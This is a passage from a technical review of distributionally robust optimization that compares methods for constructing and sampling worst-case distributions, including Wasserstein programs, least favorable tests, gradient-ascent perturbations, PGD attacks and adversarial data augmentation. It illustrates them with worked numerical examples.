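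Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that a worst case exists if the possible data values form a bounded set or if the loss is concave. But when the data are bounded, the worst case can depend on the bound. If values in the example cannot exceed $10$, the worst case puts 5% of the probability at $10$ and has an expected loss of $0.45$. If the bound is $100$, it puts 0.5% at $100$ and the expected loss is $0.495$. The expected loss rises by only 10%, but the extreme sample is ten times larger because it sits at whatever bound the modeller chose.

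### Least favorable distributions in hypothesis testing

Statisticians studied least favorable distributions long before Wasserstein DRO. In hypothesis testing, the task is to decide which of two distributions produced an observation. If both are known exactly, the best test compares their likelihoods at the observed point. In 1965, Huber made this problem robust by replacing each distribution with a set of distributions around it, allowing a small fraction of the data to come from anywhere.

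The solution is a pair of distributions, one from each set. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) defines the pair as least favorable if any likelihood ratio test between its two members does at least as well on every other pair from the two sets. For Huber's sets, the resulting test uses the ordinary likelihood ratio with its extreme values cut off, which limits the effect of one outlier on the decision. According to *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026), least favorable pairs also exist for sets based on total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event) and some other distances.

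Sequential tests collect observations until they can decide. The hardest pair determines how long the classical test takes, even when the data are easier. In *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) construct a test for total variation balls around a discrete distribution. Its stopping time depends asymptotically on the distribution that actually produced the data, and it keeps the worst-case guarantee.

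Huber assumed that the two nominal densities were known. If one puts two training sets in their place, with no points in common, the likelihood ratio is zero or infinite at every training point and his solution gives no meaningful test. Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, therefore put a Wasserstein ball around each training set. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the points of both classes together, and let $p_{ki}$ be the probability of $x_i$ in training set $k$. Their program is

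$$\max_{q,\,\pi\ge0}\ \sum_{j=1}^{n}\min\{q_{1j},q_{2j}\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i,j}\pi_{k,ij}\|x_i-x_j\|\le\delta_k,\quad \sum_j\pi_{k,ij}=p_{ki},\quad \sum_i\pi_{k,ij}=q_{kj},$$

for $k=1,2$. Here $q_{kj}$ is the worst-case probability of $x_j$ under hypothesis $k$, and $\pi_{k,ij}$ is the amount of probability that moves from $x_i$ to $x_j$. The objective is the overlap between the two distributions, which equals the smallest possible sum of the two error probabilities. Replacing each minimum with an extra variable turns this into a linear program.

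Here, probability moves only from one training point to another. Xie and colleagues show that this restriction does not weaken the worst case in their problem. To make two distributions overlap, probability from a point in one class must end up at the same location as probability from a point in the other. When transport cost is proportional to distance, no location has a lower total transport cost than the better of the two original points.

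That argument depends on the unsquared distance. Suppose each class has one point, the points are a distance $D$ apart, and each class has a squared budget of $\delta^2$ under the Wasserstein-2 distance. If probability can only move to the other class's point, the largest overlap is $2\delta^2/D^2$. Moving probability from both classes to the midpoint instead doubles the overlap to $4\delta^2/D^2$ (for small $\delta$), because moving the same probability half as far uses a quarter as much of the budget.

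### The size of the program and the missing detector

Each of the two transport plans is an $n\times n$ table. In each table, the rows for the other class's points are empty because those points have no probability to move, so the two plans have $n^2$ variables in total. Xu and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from which they use about 5,000 images per class. Telling two digits apart would then involve about 10,000 images and 100 million variables. They estimate that the computation needed to solve a linear program typically grows with the square of the number of variables, so doubling the data would require sixteen times as much computation. The number of pixels does not matter once the distances between images are known.

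The solution also gives no decision outside the training data, because the likelihood ratio test compares $q_1$ and $q_2$ at the observed point and both are zero there. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the first class has one training point, at $-2$, and the second has two, at $1$ and $3$. With both radii set to $1$, the least favorable probabilities on $-2$, $1$ and $3$ are $0.69$, $0.28$ and $0.03$ for the first class and $0.29$, $0.28$ and $0.43$ for the second. The test chooses the first class at $-2$ and the second at $3$. It ties at $1$ and is undefined at $2$, where both probabilities are zero.

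Xie and colleagues close much of this gap with a theorem that extends the test to the whole space, including new points where the likelihood ratio is undefined. The test breaks the tie at $1$ by choosing the first class with probability $0.4$. For a new observation, the theorem gives a range of probabilities that all preserve the worst-case guarantee. In this example, the range at $2$ contains only $0.2$, but at $4$ any value from $0$ to $0.2$ is allowed. To pick a value, they smooth the discrete distributions with a kernel and clip the resulting test to the permitted range. Xu and colleagues object that smoothing destroys the test's optimality. This is a fair criticism of smoothing alone, but the clipping is meant to keep the risk close to the optimum.

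### Two claims about where worst cases lie

Recent papers on generating worst-case samples often attribute these limitations to Wasserstein DRO in general. Cheng and colleagues write that the discrete worst case is "supported only on the training data" and, in the same sentence, that its samples are perturbations of training points. These claims contradict each other, because a perturbed point is no longer a training point. Zhu, Zhu and Xie also write that the worst case is supported only on the training set, and that constructing it requires solving the $n^2$ linear program.

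A worst case stays on the training points when the program lets probability move only among them. This restriction is harmless in the testing problem above and when the data can take only a fixed list of values, such as the 256 gray levels of a digital image. Gao and Kleywegt give a linear program for the second case. Elsewhere the restriction can understate the worst-case loss by more than half. In the running example with squared loss and a Wasserstein-2 radius of $\sqrt{5/3}$, the worst case on $-2$, $0$ and $4$ has an average loss of $3.33$. If probability can only move among $-1$, $0$ and $2$, the largest possible average loss is $1.56$, reached by moving all the probability at $0$ and a ninth of the probability at $-1$ to the point $2$.

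General Wasserstein solutions do move probability off the data, and the program of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn finds them without $n^2$ variables. For $n$ data points with $d$ features and a loss with $K$ concave pieces, it has $nK(d+1)$ variables. The data points interact only through the shared budget, so a solver can divide up the work. The problem can still be large, since with ten concave pieces, 5,000 images of 784 pixels give about 39 million variables. A bigger obstacle for neural networks is that their losses can rarely be written with only a few concave pieces.

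These solutions can still be criticized for being discrete, because sampling from one only returns the same few points. They also give no rule for new observations. These two limitations are the reason for learning a transport map or using Sinkhorn DRO to get a continuous worst case.

### Searching a finite part of the ambiguity set

When no exact program is available, one can search a smaller set of distributions. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this for Kernel DRO, which measures closeness by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This distance uses a kernel $k(x,v)$, a function that scores how similar two points are:

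$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(v,v')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,v)],$$

where $x,x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $v,v'$ from $Q$. Their training method works with the dual and returns no worst-case distribution, so an appendix offers two ways to recover one for a fixed $\theta$.

The first, support sampling, starts from candidate points $z_1,\dots,z_M$ and finds the probabilities $w_j$ that maximise $\sum_j w_j\,\ell(\theta,z_j)$ while keeping the distribution within $\delta$ of the data. This is a convex problem. The candidates can be random points, a grid or altered copies of the data. Their labels may be wrong, however, and Zhu, Diehl and colleagues warn that training directly on the candidates may have unforeseen consequences.

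The second search keeps the probability $1/n$ on each data point and looks for displacements $d_i$ that maximise the average of $\ell(\theta,x_i+d_i)$ under the same limit. With a Gaussian kernel this problem is usually not convex, so a solver may stop at a local maximum. The solver can always start from $d_i=0$, which satisfies the limit.

Both searches cover only part of the ambiguity set, so the values they find are lower bounds on the true worst-case risk. A one-point example from the same paper shows the size of the error. The data point is $0$, the loss at $\theta=0$ is $\max(|v|-1,0)$, the kernel is $\exp(-(x-v)^2/4)$, and the radius is $\sqrt{2-2/e}$, about $1.12$. Suppose also that values must lie between $-3$ and $3$, so no distribution can have an expected loss above $2$.

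| Search | Highest expected loss found |
|---|---|
| Support sampling, candidate 0 only | 0 |
| Support sampling, candidates 0 and 2 | 1 |
| Support sampling, candidates −3, 0 and 3 | 1.98 |
| Perturbation of the data point | 1 |

Support sampling misses points between or beyond its candidates. Perturbation can reach any position, but it must move all of a data point's probability together, so the limit allows it to move a distance of at most $2$. Dividing the probability between $-3$ and $3$ allows almost all of it to move further.

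A model that does well on samples from either search may therefore still do badly on another distribution within the same radius. The dual would normally give an upper bound to compare with these values. In Kernel DRO, this bound comes from a smooth function that must lie above the loss everywhere, but the batch algorithm enforces this only at chosen points. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues warn against checking only the data points. In the one-point example, doing so gives a worst-case risk of zero, but a distribution in the ambiguity set that puts half its probability at $2$ has an expected loss of one half.

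## Has generating worst-case samples been neglected, and why?

Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (December 2025) that researchers had studied the theory and applications of Wasserstein DRO extensively but had paid "much less attention" to constructing worst-case distributions or sampling from them. Zhu, Zhu and Xie make almost the same claim in a paper they posted in December 2024 and revised in July 2026.

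Linglingzhi Zhu, Yunqin Zhu and Yao Xie wrote both papers, one of them with Xiuyuan Cheng, so these are not two independent opinions. Both papers contain the words "comparatively less attention has been given to the explicit generation of", followed by "worst-case samples" in one and "the worst-case distribution" in the other. Each paper then proposes a method to fill the gap, so the authors have a reason to present the gap as large.

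Neither paper supports the claim with a count of publications. Both cite surveys and well-known theory papers to show how much theory exists, but the comparison with sampling rests on the authors' judgement. They know the subject well, but they are one research group assessing its own specialty. Xie also co-wrote the papers on FlowDRO, on the linear program for robust hypothesis tests, and on Sinkhorn DRO, which adds an entropy term to the Wasserstein distance so that the worst case spreads out smoothly.

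### Surveys, experiments and software

Overviews of DRO usually sort it by ambiguity set. The monograph *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) divides the literature into two branches this way, and Zhu, Diehl and colleagues use three in their paper on Kernel DRO: moment constraints, divergences such as KL, and Wasserstein distances. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also reports which kind of solvable problem each type of set leads to. Readers can't tell from any of these divisions which methods return samples.

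Four of the ten sections in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues cover duality, convex reformulations and the link to regularization. These four fill about 80 of the 190 pages before the references. No section title mentions sampling. The survey reviews Sinkhorn ambiguity sets, one of the main ways to obtain a continuous worst-case distribution, only briefly, citing lack of space.

Experiments can also leave out the worst-case distribution even when a method for finding it is available. The main text of the Kernel DRO paper plots one for a least-squares problem with five data points, to illustrate the dual. In the plot, the smooth function that bounds the loss from above touches it exactly where the worst-case distribution has its probability. In a larger experiment, a neural network tells handwritten zeros from ones. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues tested it with projected gradient descent (PGD),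 a standard attack that changes each image within a fixed distance to raise the loss, rather than with samples from the worst-case distribution of their own ambiguity set.

Software gives more concrete evidence, because we can check whether a library has a function that returns the worst case. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) comes with a tool for PyTorch, a common framework for training neural networks. With three extra lines of code, the user can choose one of four robust objectives and compute it from the losses of the current batch. The tool receives only the losses, not the data points, so it can give a hard example more weight but cannot move it.

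*DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer library, dro, that goes further. The library combines 14 formulations of DRO with different models to give 79 methods. An appendix lists a function that computes the worst-case distribution for a trained model. The function solves the inner maximisation directly for divergences such as KL and uses an approximation for the Wasserstein distance. Some approximation is unavoidable because the library supports robust logistic regression with fixed labels, which has no worst-case distribution.

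The *dro* library returns worst-case distributions, but only for linear models. Its page for version 0.4.3, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, lists the function as a diagnostic for those models. The page also lists five DRO methods for neural networks, including Wasserstein and Sinkhorn versions, but no such function for any of them. Zhu, Zhu and Xie cite the library as an example of recent progress on efficient solvers, in the same sentence where they claim that the worst case has been neglected. They don't mention that it returns worst-case distributions for linear models, but the lack of a listed function for neural networks supports their claim.

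### Research on worst-case distributions

The claim that generating worst-case samples has been neglected is too strong if it includes constructing worst-case distributions. Kuhn and colleagues report "significant efforts" to characterise extremal distributions, another name for worst-case distributions. Eleven pages of their survey mostly cover when the inner maximisation attains its highest value, meaning that a worst-case distribution exists. Another 32 pages solve the maximisation analytically by finding a distribution and a dual solution with the same value, which shows that the distribution is a worst case. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn gave extremal distributions their own subsection as early as 2015 in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*.

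This work continues in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (2026), which isolates the inner maximisation and compares a new algorithm for it with the leading commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK. The experiments also evaluate the resulting worst-case distributions for accuracy and sparsity (how few points they use). Sparsity suits an analyst who wants to read through a handful of bad scenarios, but not someone who needs thousands of varied samples.

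Research on financial risk measures has its own tradition of studying worst-case distributions. *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions* (2026) describes a line of work, going back at least to 2003, on the highest risk compatible with known moments and the distributions that attain it. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) calls such distributions extremal laws and fixes the risk measure to find the worst-case distribution of losses. Sampling is hardly a problem in this setting because a loss is a single number. Once the quantiles of the worst case are known, one can generate a sample by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and taking the quantile at that level, but this shortcut isn't available for an image with thousands of pixels.

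Adversarial training is the most obvious counterexample to the claim of neglect, because deep-learning researchers have been producing perturbed inputs for more than a decade. Cheng and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that adversarial training works on individual samples or their immediate surroundings, whereas DRO concerns an adversarial distribution for the whole data set.

The distinction is small, because the penalised problem also moves each data point independently. But a PGD attack gives every input the same limit, while a Wasserstein ball limits only the average squared distance, so the adversary can move points further where that raises the loss more. In the running example, with $\theta=0$, the worst case moves the points $-1$, $0$ and $2$ by distances of $1$, $0$ and $2$ and reaches an average loss of $3.33$. An attack that moves each point by $1.29$, to $-2.29$,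 $1.29$ and $3.29$, has the same average squared distance. The attacked points therefore form a distribution inside the ambiguity set, but their average loss is only $2.96$.

There are exceptions even among methods designed for DRO, and Cheng and colleagues cite some of them. One earlier method represents the adversary's distribution with a neural generative model, and another builds the ambiguity set from diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. A third is FlowDRO, which Xu, Lee, Cheng and Xie first posted in 2023.

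### A narrower claim

The evidence supports the claim that reusable samplers have been neglected. A reusable sampler draws from an approximation to the worst-case distribution, works when the loss comes from a neural network, and accepts new data without a fresh search for each point. Earlier methods had some of these properties. Convex programs find exact worst cases for suitable losses, extremal distributions can be sampled in one dimension, and adversarial attacks handle neural networks but start again with every input. Few methods before FlowDRO combined all three properties, and a general-purpose library still offers no worst-case distribution for a neural network.

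The delay was also shorter than "neglected" suggests. The convex program for Wasserstein worst cases dates from 2015, and FlowDRO followed eight years later. By 2026 Cheng, Zhu and Xie had enough material for a tutorial on generative models in operations research. They still describe their focus on constructing distributions through transport maps as somewhat different from the usual emphasis in Wasserstein DRO on defining an ambiguity set and optimising against it. Much of this newer work comes from Xie and a small circle of co-authors, which is consistent with few other groups working on the problem.

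### Scattered names

The topic may seem more neglected than it is because related work uses different terms. This is an inference, but the literature reviews in these papers support it. *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions* treats research on risk measures and DRO as two separate streams, though both look for distributions that maximise an expected cost or a risk. A search for one term would miss most of the related work, so any count of papers would be hard to trust.

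| Term | Where researchers use it | What they usually produce |
|---|---|---|
| Extremal distribution | Wasserstein DRO | A list of points with probabilities |
| Extremal law | Financial risk measures | A distribution of one loss amount |
| Least favorable distribution | Hypothesis testing, some DRO | A pair of distributions, or one distribution |
| Worst-case scenario | Robust decision trees | Data shifts found while solving the problem |
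| Adversarial example | Deep learning | An altered copy of one input |

Different names cannot explain the whole gap, however. Someone who knew all five terms would still have found few reusable samplers before 2023.

### Decisions without distributions

A more substantial explanation is that most users of DRO want a decision or a trained model. No source gives this as the cause of neglect, but it fits descriptions of the field. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists two uses in machine learning, robust training and understanding existing learning objectives. Its examples from power systems and robotics include setting the output of power plants and planning safe paths. None of these uses requires anyone to look at a worst-case sample.

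Duality made this possible, since it gives the robust objective without a search over distributions. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues trace the modern form of the approach to a 1962 paper by Isii and write that such methods "typically seek a sharp upper bound via duality". This documents duality's influence on the field, but it is an inference that duality drew attention away from sampling. Decision trees provide a check on that inference, because *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* notes that for trees the inner problem "cannot be dualized away". Researchers instead generate worst-case scenarios one after another, adding each to the problem as a new constraint and solving again, although they do so only as a step towards a robust tree.

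In *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Gao and Xie (2021) raise the concern that Wasserstein DRO may guard against the wrong distributions and so lead to overly cautious decisions. A user who has only the decision and its worst-case value cannot check for this, because judging whether the worst-case points are realistic requires seeing them.

### Cost and discreteness

Cheng and colleagues and Zhu, Zhu and Xie identify some obstacles: exact solutions are computationally demanding and discrete, and samples are lacking for unseen data. They describe these as defects of existing methods and don't explicitly say that they caused the neglect, but that is a short inference.

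The obstacles are real but vary in severity, since the convex program from 2015 avoids the largest linear programs for some losses. Pointwise methods keep the classifier fixed and only have to search for each new input's worst-case position, so "retraining", the word both papers use, overstates the work. The search does require repeated gradients through the classifier, as Zhu, Zhu and Xie point out, so the computation becomes substantial with a large network and many inputs.

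The difficulty of solving the robust objective also explains why researchers worked on that before generating worst-case samples. Wang, Gao and Xie describe Wasserstein DRO as computationally challenging outside special combinations of loss and transport cost, and Liu and colleagues write that only heuristic or approximate algorithms exist for neural networks and tree ensembles. The coverage of dro fits this explanation, as it provides worst-case distributions for linear models, where exact solvers work, but not for the other models.

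### Late tools

Reusable samplers also could not be built until there were models that could represent them, though this is again an inference. Brenier's theorem, a result in optimal transport from around 1990, guarantees that when $P$ has a density and finite variance, a single map carries it to any $Q$ with finite variance while moving points the smallest average squared distance. The theorem does not supply the map. Fitting one in high dimensions takes a flexible function and a stable way to train it, and the flow and diffusion models that the 2026 tutorial relies on matured only in the 2020s.

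The late arrival of suitable tools explains when good samplers appeared better than it explains why so few people tried to build them. Generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce samples that another cannot tell from real data, appeared in 2014, a year before the convex program. Cheng and colleagues cite work that uses such networks to create adversarial inputs. Researchers therefore had a tool for learning to generate worst cases almost from the start of modern Wasserstein DRO, though it was hard to train.

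### No common yardstick

A better worst-case sample is harder to define than a better solver. Liu and colleagues made a clear improvement when they cut the time to fit one kernel-based DRO model on 1,000 data points from 261 seconds to 0.8. For generative models in operations research, however, the 2026 tutorial calls evaluation "inherently task-dependent".

In one of its examples, Cheng, Zhu and Xie trained a model on 245,472 records of power outages in ten counties around Atlanta and used it to generate ordinary outage scenarios. They compared the generated outages with real ones using the maximum mean discrepancy (0.015), the distribution within selected counties, and the correlations between counties. These checks need real data from the distribution that the model is meant to reproduce. Nobody has recorded data from a worst-case distribution, so the same checks cannot be run on worst-case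 samples.

A lack of agreed tests may also have discouraged research, but this inference is weaker because a partial test has always existed. For a fixed model and a fixed $\gamma$, we can rank any two samplers by the penalised objective. In the running example, a map that multiplies each point by $1.5$ scores $1.46$, and the exact map, which doubles each point, scores $1.67$. The score shows how close a sampler comes to solving the inner maximisation, but researchers have no agreed test of whether its samples are plausible or useful.

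## How are worst-case samples found one data point at a time?

The penalised inner maximisation splits into one search per data point, so the most direct way to generate worst-case samples is to run those searches. Sinha and colleagues do this inside the training procedure described earlier, which later papers call the Wasserstein robust method (WRM). For a nominal point $x$, the method looks for the $v$ that maximises $\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x\|^2$, where $\lambda=1/(2\gamma)$ as before. It starts at $v=x$ and repeats the step

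$$v\leftarrow v+\eta\big[\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v)-2\lambda(v-x)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first term in the bracket pushes the point towards higher loss. The second pulls it back towards $x$, and pulls harder the farther the point has gone. The result is a pointwise perturbation.

For labelled data, Sinha and colleagues set the transport cost of changing a label to infinity, so only the features can change. The same method can restrict the adversary to part of an input, such as a small region of an image.

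### The ascent on the running example

With $\theta=0$, $\lambda=1$ and a step size of $1/2$, the bracket equals $v-2(v-x)=2x-v$, so each step moves $v$ half the remaining distance to $2x$. For $x=2$, $v$ starts at $2$, moves to $3$, $3.5$ and $3.75$, and approaches $4$.

| Steps | Points | Average loss | Mean squared movement | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, 2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
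| 1 | −1.5, 0, 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 1.46 |
| 2 | −1.75, 0, 3.5 | 2.55 | 0.94 | 1.61 |
| 3 | −1.875, 0, 3.75 | 2.93 | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| 4 | −1.94, 0, 3.88 | 3.13 | 1.46 | 1.66 |
| Limit | −2, 0, 4 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

After three steps the penalised value is within 1% of its maximum, but the average loss is still 12% too low, because the loss is still changing where the penalised objective flattens near its peak. A solver that uses only the penalised value to decide when to stop can therefore return samples that are noticeably milder than the true worst case.

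The search takes several steps because the correct movement depends on the slope at the destination. At the peak the bracket is zero, which gives $v=x+\gamma\nabla_v\ell(\theta,v)$. Xu and colleagues identify this as a backward Euler step, a standard implicit method for following a gradient. In the example, the slope at $4$ is $4$, and the required movement is half of that, or $2$. A single ordinary gradient step with step size $\gamma$ uses the slope at the starting point, which is $2$, and stops at $3$.

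### Why a strong penalty makes the search easy

The condition $2\lambda>L$ from robust training, where $L$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, ensures that the loss minus the transport cost has a single peak. The loss curves upward by at most $L$ in any direction and the transport cost by $2\lambda$ in every direction, so their difference curves downward by at least $2\lambda-L$. The slope of the difference is therefore zero only at the peak, and each step of gradient ascent, with a suitable step size, shrinks the distance to the peak by at least a fixed factor.

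Convergence slows as the penalty weakens. At $\gamma=0.9$, the point $2$ should move to $20$, but with a step size of $1/2$, each step covers only an eighteenth of the remaining distance. After 15 steps, the number Sinha and colleagues used in their experiments, the point has reached only $12.4$. On a line, one could take longer steps. But a neural network's loss curves differently in different directions, and the step has to be short enough for the most sharply curved one.

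Training tolerates some error in the inner search. Sinha and colleagues prove that WRM approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective (a point where its gradient is zero) at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, up to a fixed error. This error is proportional to how far the inner search stops below its maximum. It does not build up over training, but it grows as $2\lambda$ approaches $L$.

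"Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training" recommends exponential linear units (ELUs), a smooth substitute for ReLUs, because its theory needs a smooth loss. The paper compares the two in a small test with circular symmetry, where a network must separate points near the origin from points farther away. The paper's training method, WRM, found a symmetric boundary with ELUs and a lopsided one with ReLUs.

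Nobody knows $L$ exactly for a trained network, but one can compute the curvature of the loss at each training point. For an ELU network trained on MNIST digits, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data at the main penalty setting. When the penalty was halved, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the data. The curvature at a training point describes the loss only near that point, so these percentages are an approximate check of strong concavity.

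### What the certificate guarantees

The dual bounds the worst-case loss around the training set for any fixed $\lambda$. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues extends this to the unknown distribution $P_0$ that produced the data. Write $\phi_\lambda(\theta,x)$ for the maximum of $\ell(\theta,v)-\lambda\|v-x\|^2$ over $v$. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability

$$\max_{Q:\,W_2(P_0,Q)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,v)]\;\le\;\lambda\delta^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(\theta,x_i)+\varepsilon_n$$

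for every $\theta$, $\delta$ and $\lambda$ at once. The term $\varepsilon_n$ covers the error of estimating from $n$ points and shrinks as $n$ grows. Because the statement holds for all $\theta$ together, it applies to whatever parameters training happens to produce.

Without $\varepsilon_n$, the bound for the running example at $\lambda=1$ is $\delta^2+5/3$. It is exact, at $3.33$, when $\delta^2$ equals the mean squared movement of the worst-case points, $5/3$. At $\delta^2=0.5$ the bound is $2.17$ and the true value is $2.00$; at $\delta^2=4$ they are $5.67$ and $5.42$. A search at one penalty therefore gives a valid bound for every radius, and the bound is tightest at the radius the points reached.

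The guarantee covers only the average loss, not the loss on any one input, and the bound may be high. Sinha and colleagues concede that $\varepsilon_n$ may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave it out when they plot the certificate. As an alternative, they apply the dual directly to a test set. This needs no error term, but it covers only distributions near those test examples.

The upper bound depends on computing $\phi_\lambda$ correctly. If the search stops at a local maximum below the global one, it underestimates $\phi_\lambda$, and the result may no longer be an upper bound.

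### One limit for every point, or a limit on the average

A PGD attack limits how far an input can move to a distance $\varepsilon$, instead of penalizing the movement. Whenever a step to increase the loss takes the input beyond this limit, the attack moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Adversarial training with PGD then updates the model on the attacked inputs.

Using the same $\varepsilon$ for every input can greatly affect the worst case. The device from the earlier section has readings of $-1$, $0$ and $2$, and fails at $3$ and above or $-3$ and below. If no reading may move more than $0.9$, none of them fails. A Wasserstein-2 ball of radius $0.9$ limits only the mean squared movement, to $0.81$. Moving the reading $2$ to $3$ contributes $0.33$ to that mean, and the remaining $0.48$ is enough to move about 36% of the probability at $-1$ to $-3$. The failure probability rises from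 zero to $0.45$.

Xu and colleagues state the general result that, at the same radius, the exact distributional worst case is at least as damaging as the exact pointwise attack. To prove this, let $T_\varepsilon$ send each $x$ to its worst position within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, and let $Q_\varepsilon$ be the resulting distribution.

1. Moving points by $T_\varepsilon$ is one way of turning $P$ into $Q_\varepsilon$, and $W_2$ measures the cheapest way, so $W_2(P,Q_\varepsilon)^2\le\mathbb{E}\|T_\varepsilon(x)-x\|^2\le\varepsilon^2$.
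2. Hence $Q_\varepsilon$ lies in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and the highest expected loss over that ball is at least the expected loss under $Q_\varepsilon$.

The result compares exact solutions, and an approximate solver can lose the advantage. In the running example, the ascent in the table reaches an average loss of only $2.93$ after three steps because it has not yet used its whole budget. The best pointwise attack with a limit of $1.29$ reaches $2.96$, and the ascent does not overtake it until the fourth step.

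PGD can also fall short of its own optimum. The loss has zero slope at the point $0$, so an attack that starts there never moves, which leaves the average loss at $2.68$ instead of $2.96$. A random starting point would avoid this. If a distributional solver finds a lower average loss than PGD with the same radius and distance measure, the theorem implies that it has missed the worst case.

Which adversary to use depends on the purpose, even though the distributional one is more damaging. A limit on each input suits an attacker who can alter every image slightly without being noticed. The distributional adversary's limit on the average change better suits a shift in the population, where some cases may change a great deal and others not at all.

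### Adding worst-case points in rounds

WRM discards each worst-case point after one parameter update. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, keep them. They wanted a model trained on one kind of image to work on other kinds that nobody had collected, such as street scenes in different weather. Their procedure runs in rounds:

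1. Train the model for a fixed number of steps on the current data set.
2. Draw as many points from that set as there were originals, and move each one uphill on the loss minus the transport cost.
3. Add the moved points to the data set with their old labels, and start the next round.

After the last round, the model trains on all the data collected. For handwritten digits, Volpi and colleagues started with 10,000 images and used 100 training steps per round and 15 ascent steps per moved image.

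Keeping earlier points changes the training problem, because the model no longer trains only against the current worst case. After two rounds, the original points still make up a third of the data, and some of the added points were hard for an older version of the model but may be easy for the new one.

Points can travel farther than one penalised search would allow, because the cost in each round counts from the point's latest position. With $\theta$ held at $0$ and $\gamma=1/2$, the point $2$ moves to $4$ in the first round, and that copy moves to $8$ in the second. WRM would return to $2$ and find $4$ every time. (The formula in the paper always starts from the previous round's points. The pseudocode draws from the whole enlarged set, so some originals start afresh.)

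Volpi and colleagues also measure the distance between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for two images, rather than between their pixels, because two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel. They expect this to allow large visible changes, such as new colours, while preserving what the image shows. Because this distance depends on the network's parameters, the ambiguity set changes during training.

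For strong penalties they work out where a point goes. If $z$ is its position in the hidden layer, and $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss there, the new position is approximately

$$z+\gamma\,(I-\gamma H)^{-1}g .$$

This is a Newton step, which uses curvature as well as slope, and the penalty keeps it short. The formula is exact for a quadratic loss. In the running example it gives $2+\tfrac12\cdot2\cdot2=4$. The derivation assumes that every possible hidden-layer output comes from some input, which may not hold for real networks.

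The experiments mostly used much weaker penalties than the theory covers. Since nobody knows in advance how far new data will lie from the training data, Volpi and colleagues trained seven models, with $1/\gamma$ running from $1$ down to one millionth, and used the most confident model for each test image. They call this choice a heuristic. The weakest penalties restrict the images so little that how far they moved probably depended more on the number of ascent steps, which was 15, than on the penalty.

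### Tuning the multiplier to match a radius

WRM fixes the penalty $\lambda$, which determines the radius. Sinha and colleagues measure that radius and use it as PGD's limit to compare the two methods. A modeller who starts with a radius $\delta$ has to find the $\lambda$ that produces it.

The dual supplies a rule. Let $m(\lambda)$ be the mean squared movement of the worst-case points at price $\lambda$. By the envelope theorem, the slope of the dual bound in $\lambda$ is $\delta^2-m(\lambda)$, so gradient descent with step size $\zeta$ gives

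$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\zeta\big[\delta^2-m(\lambda)\big].$$

The penalty $\lambda$ on movement rises when the points' mean squared movement exceeds $\delta^2$ and falls when it is below $\delta^2$. In the running example, where $\delta^2=5/3$, the mean squared movement at the starting value $\lambda=2$ is only $0.19$, so $\lambda$ falls. With step size $\zeta=0.15$, it moves through $1.78$, $1.57$, $1.37$, $1.20$, $1.08$ and $1.02$ toward $1$.

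Starting with $\lambda$ too low is riskier. At $\lambda=0.6$, the points move so far that $m(\lambda)$ is about $42$, and the same rule raises $\lambda$ to $6.6$. At $\lambda=0.5$ or below, the search has no maximum.

*Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge* (Sul, Theodoropoulos et al., 2026) uses this rule in a generative model. A Schrödinger bridge is a random process that carries samples from a starting distribution to a target distribution, for example from photographs of women to photographs of men. The paper trains the process against the worst starting distribution within a given radius. The loss of a starting point is the expected effort of steering it, plus a penalty for ending away from the target.

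Sul and colleagues' algorithm takes a small batch of starting points and moves them by gradient ascent until they almost stop. It then compares their mean squared movement with $\delta^2$, adjusts $\lambda$, and repeats with a fresh batch. Computing the gradient would normally require differentiating through the whole simulated process. The algorithm avoids this by using a result from control theory. Under optimal steering, the gradient of the cost at the start is minus the first steering command, which the network already computes. On a two-dimensional task, the gradient computed this way pointed in nearly the same direction as the true gradient and was within 8% of its size.

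In a run on that task with $\delta^2=12$, $\lambda$ fell from $5.70$ at epoch 10 to $3.63$ at epoch 20 and ended at $3.48$. At every reported epoch from 25 onward, the mean squared movement was within 0.5% of the target. This shows that the rule can meet a target radius, but the points can still move in the wrong direction. Sul and colleagues note that only a global maximiser bounds the loss under every other distribution in the set, and that approximate updates may not reach one.

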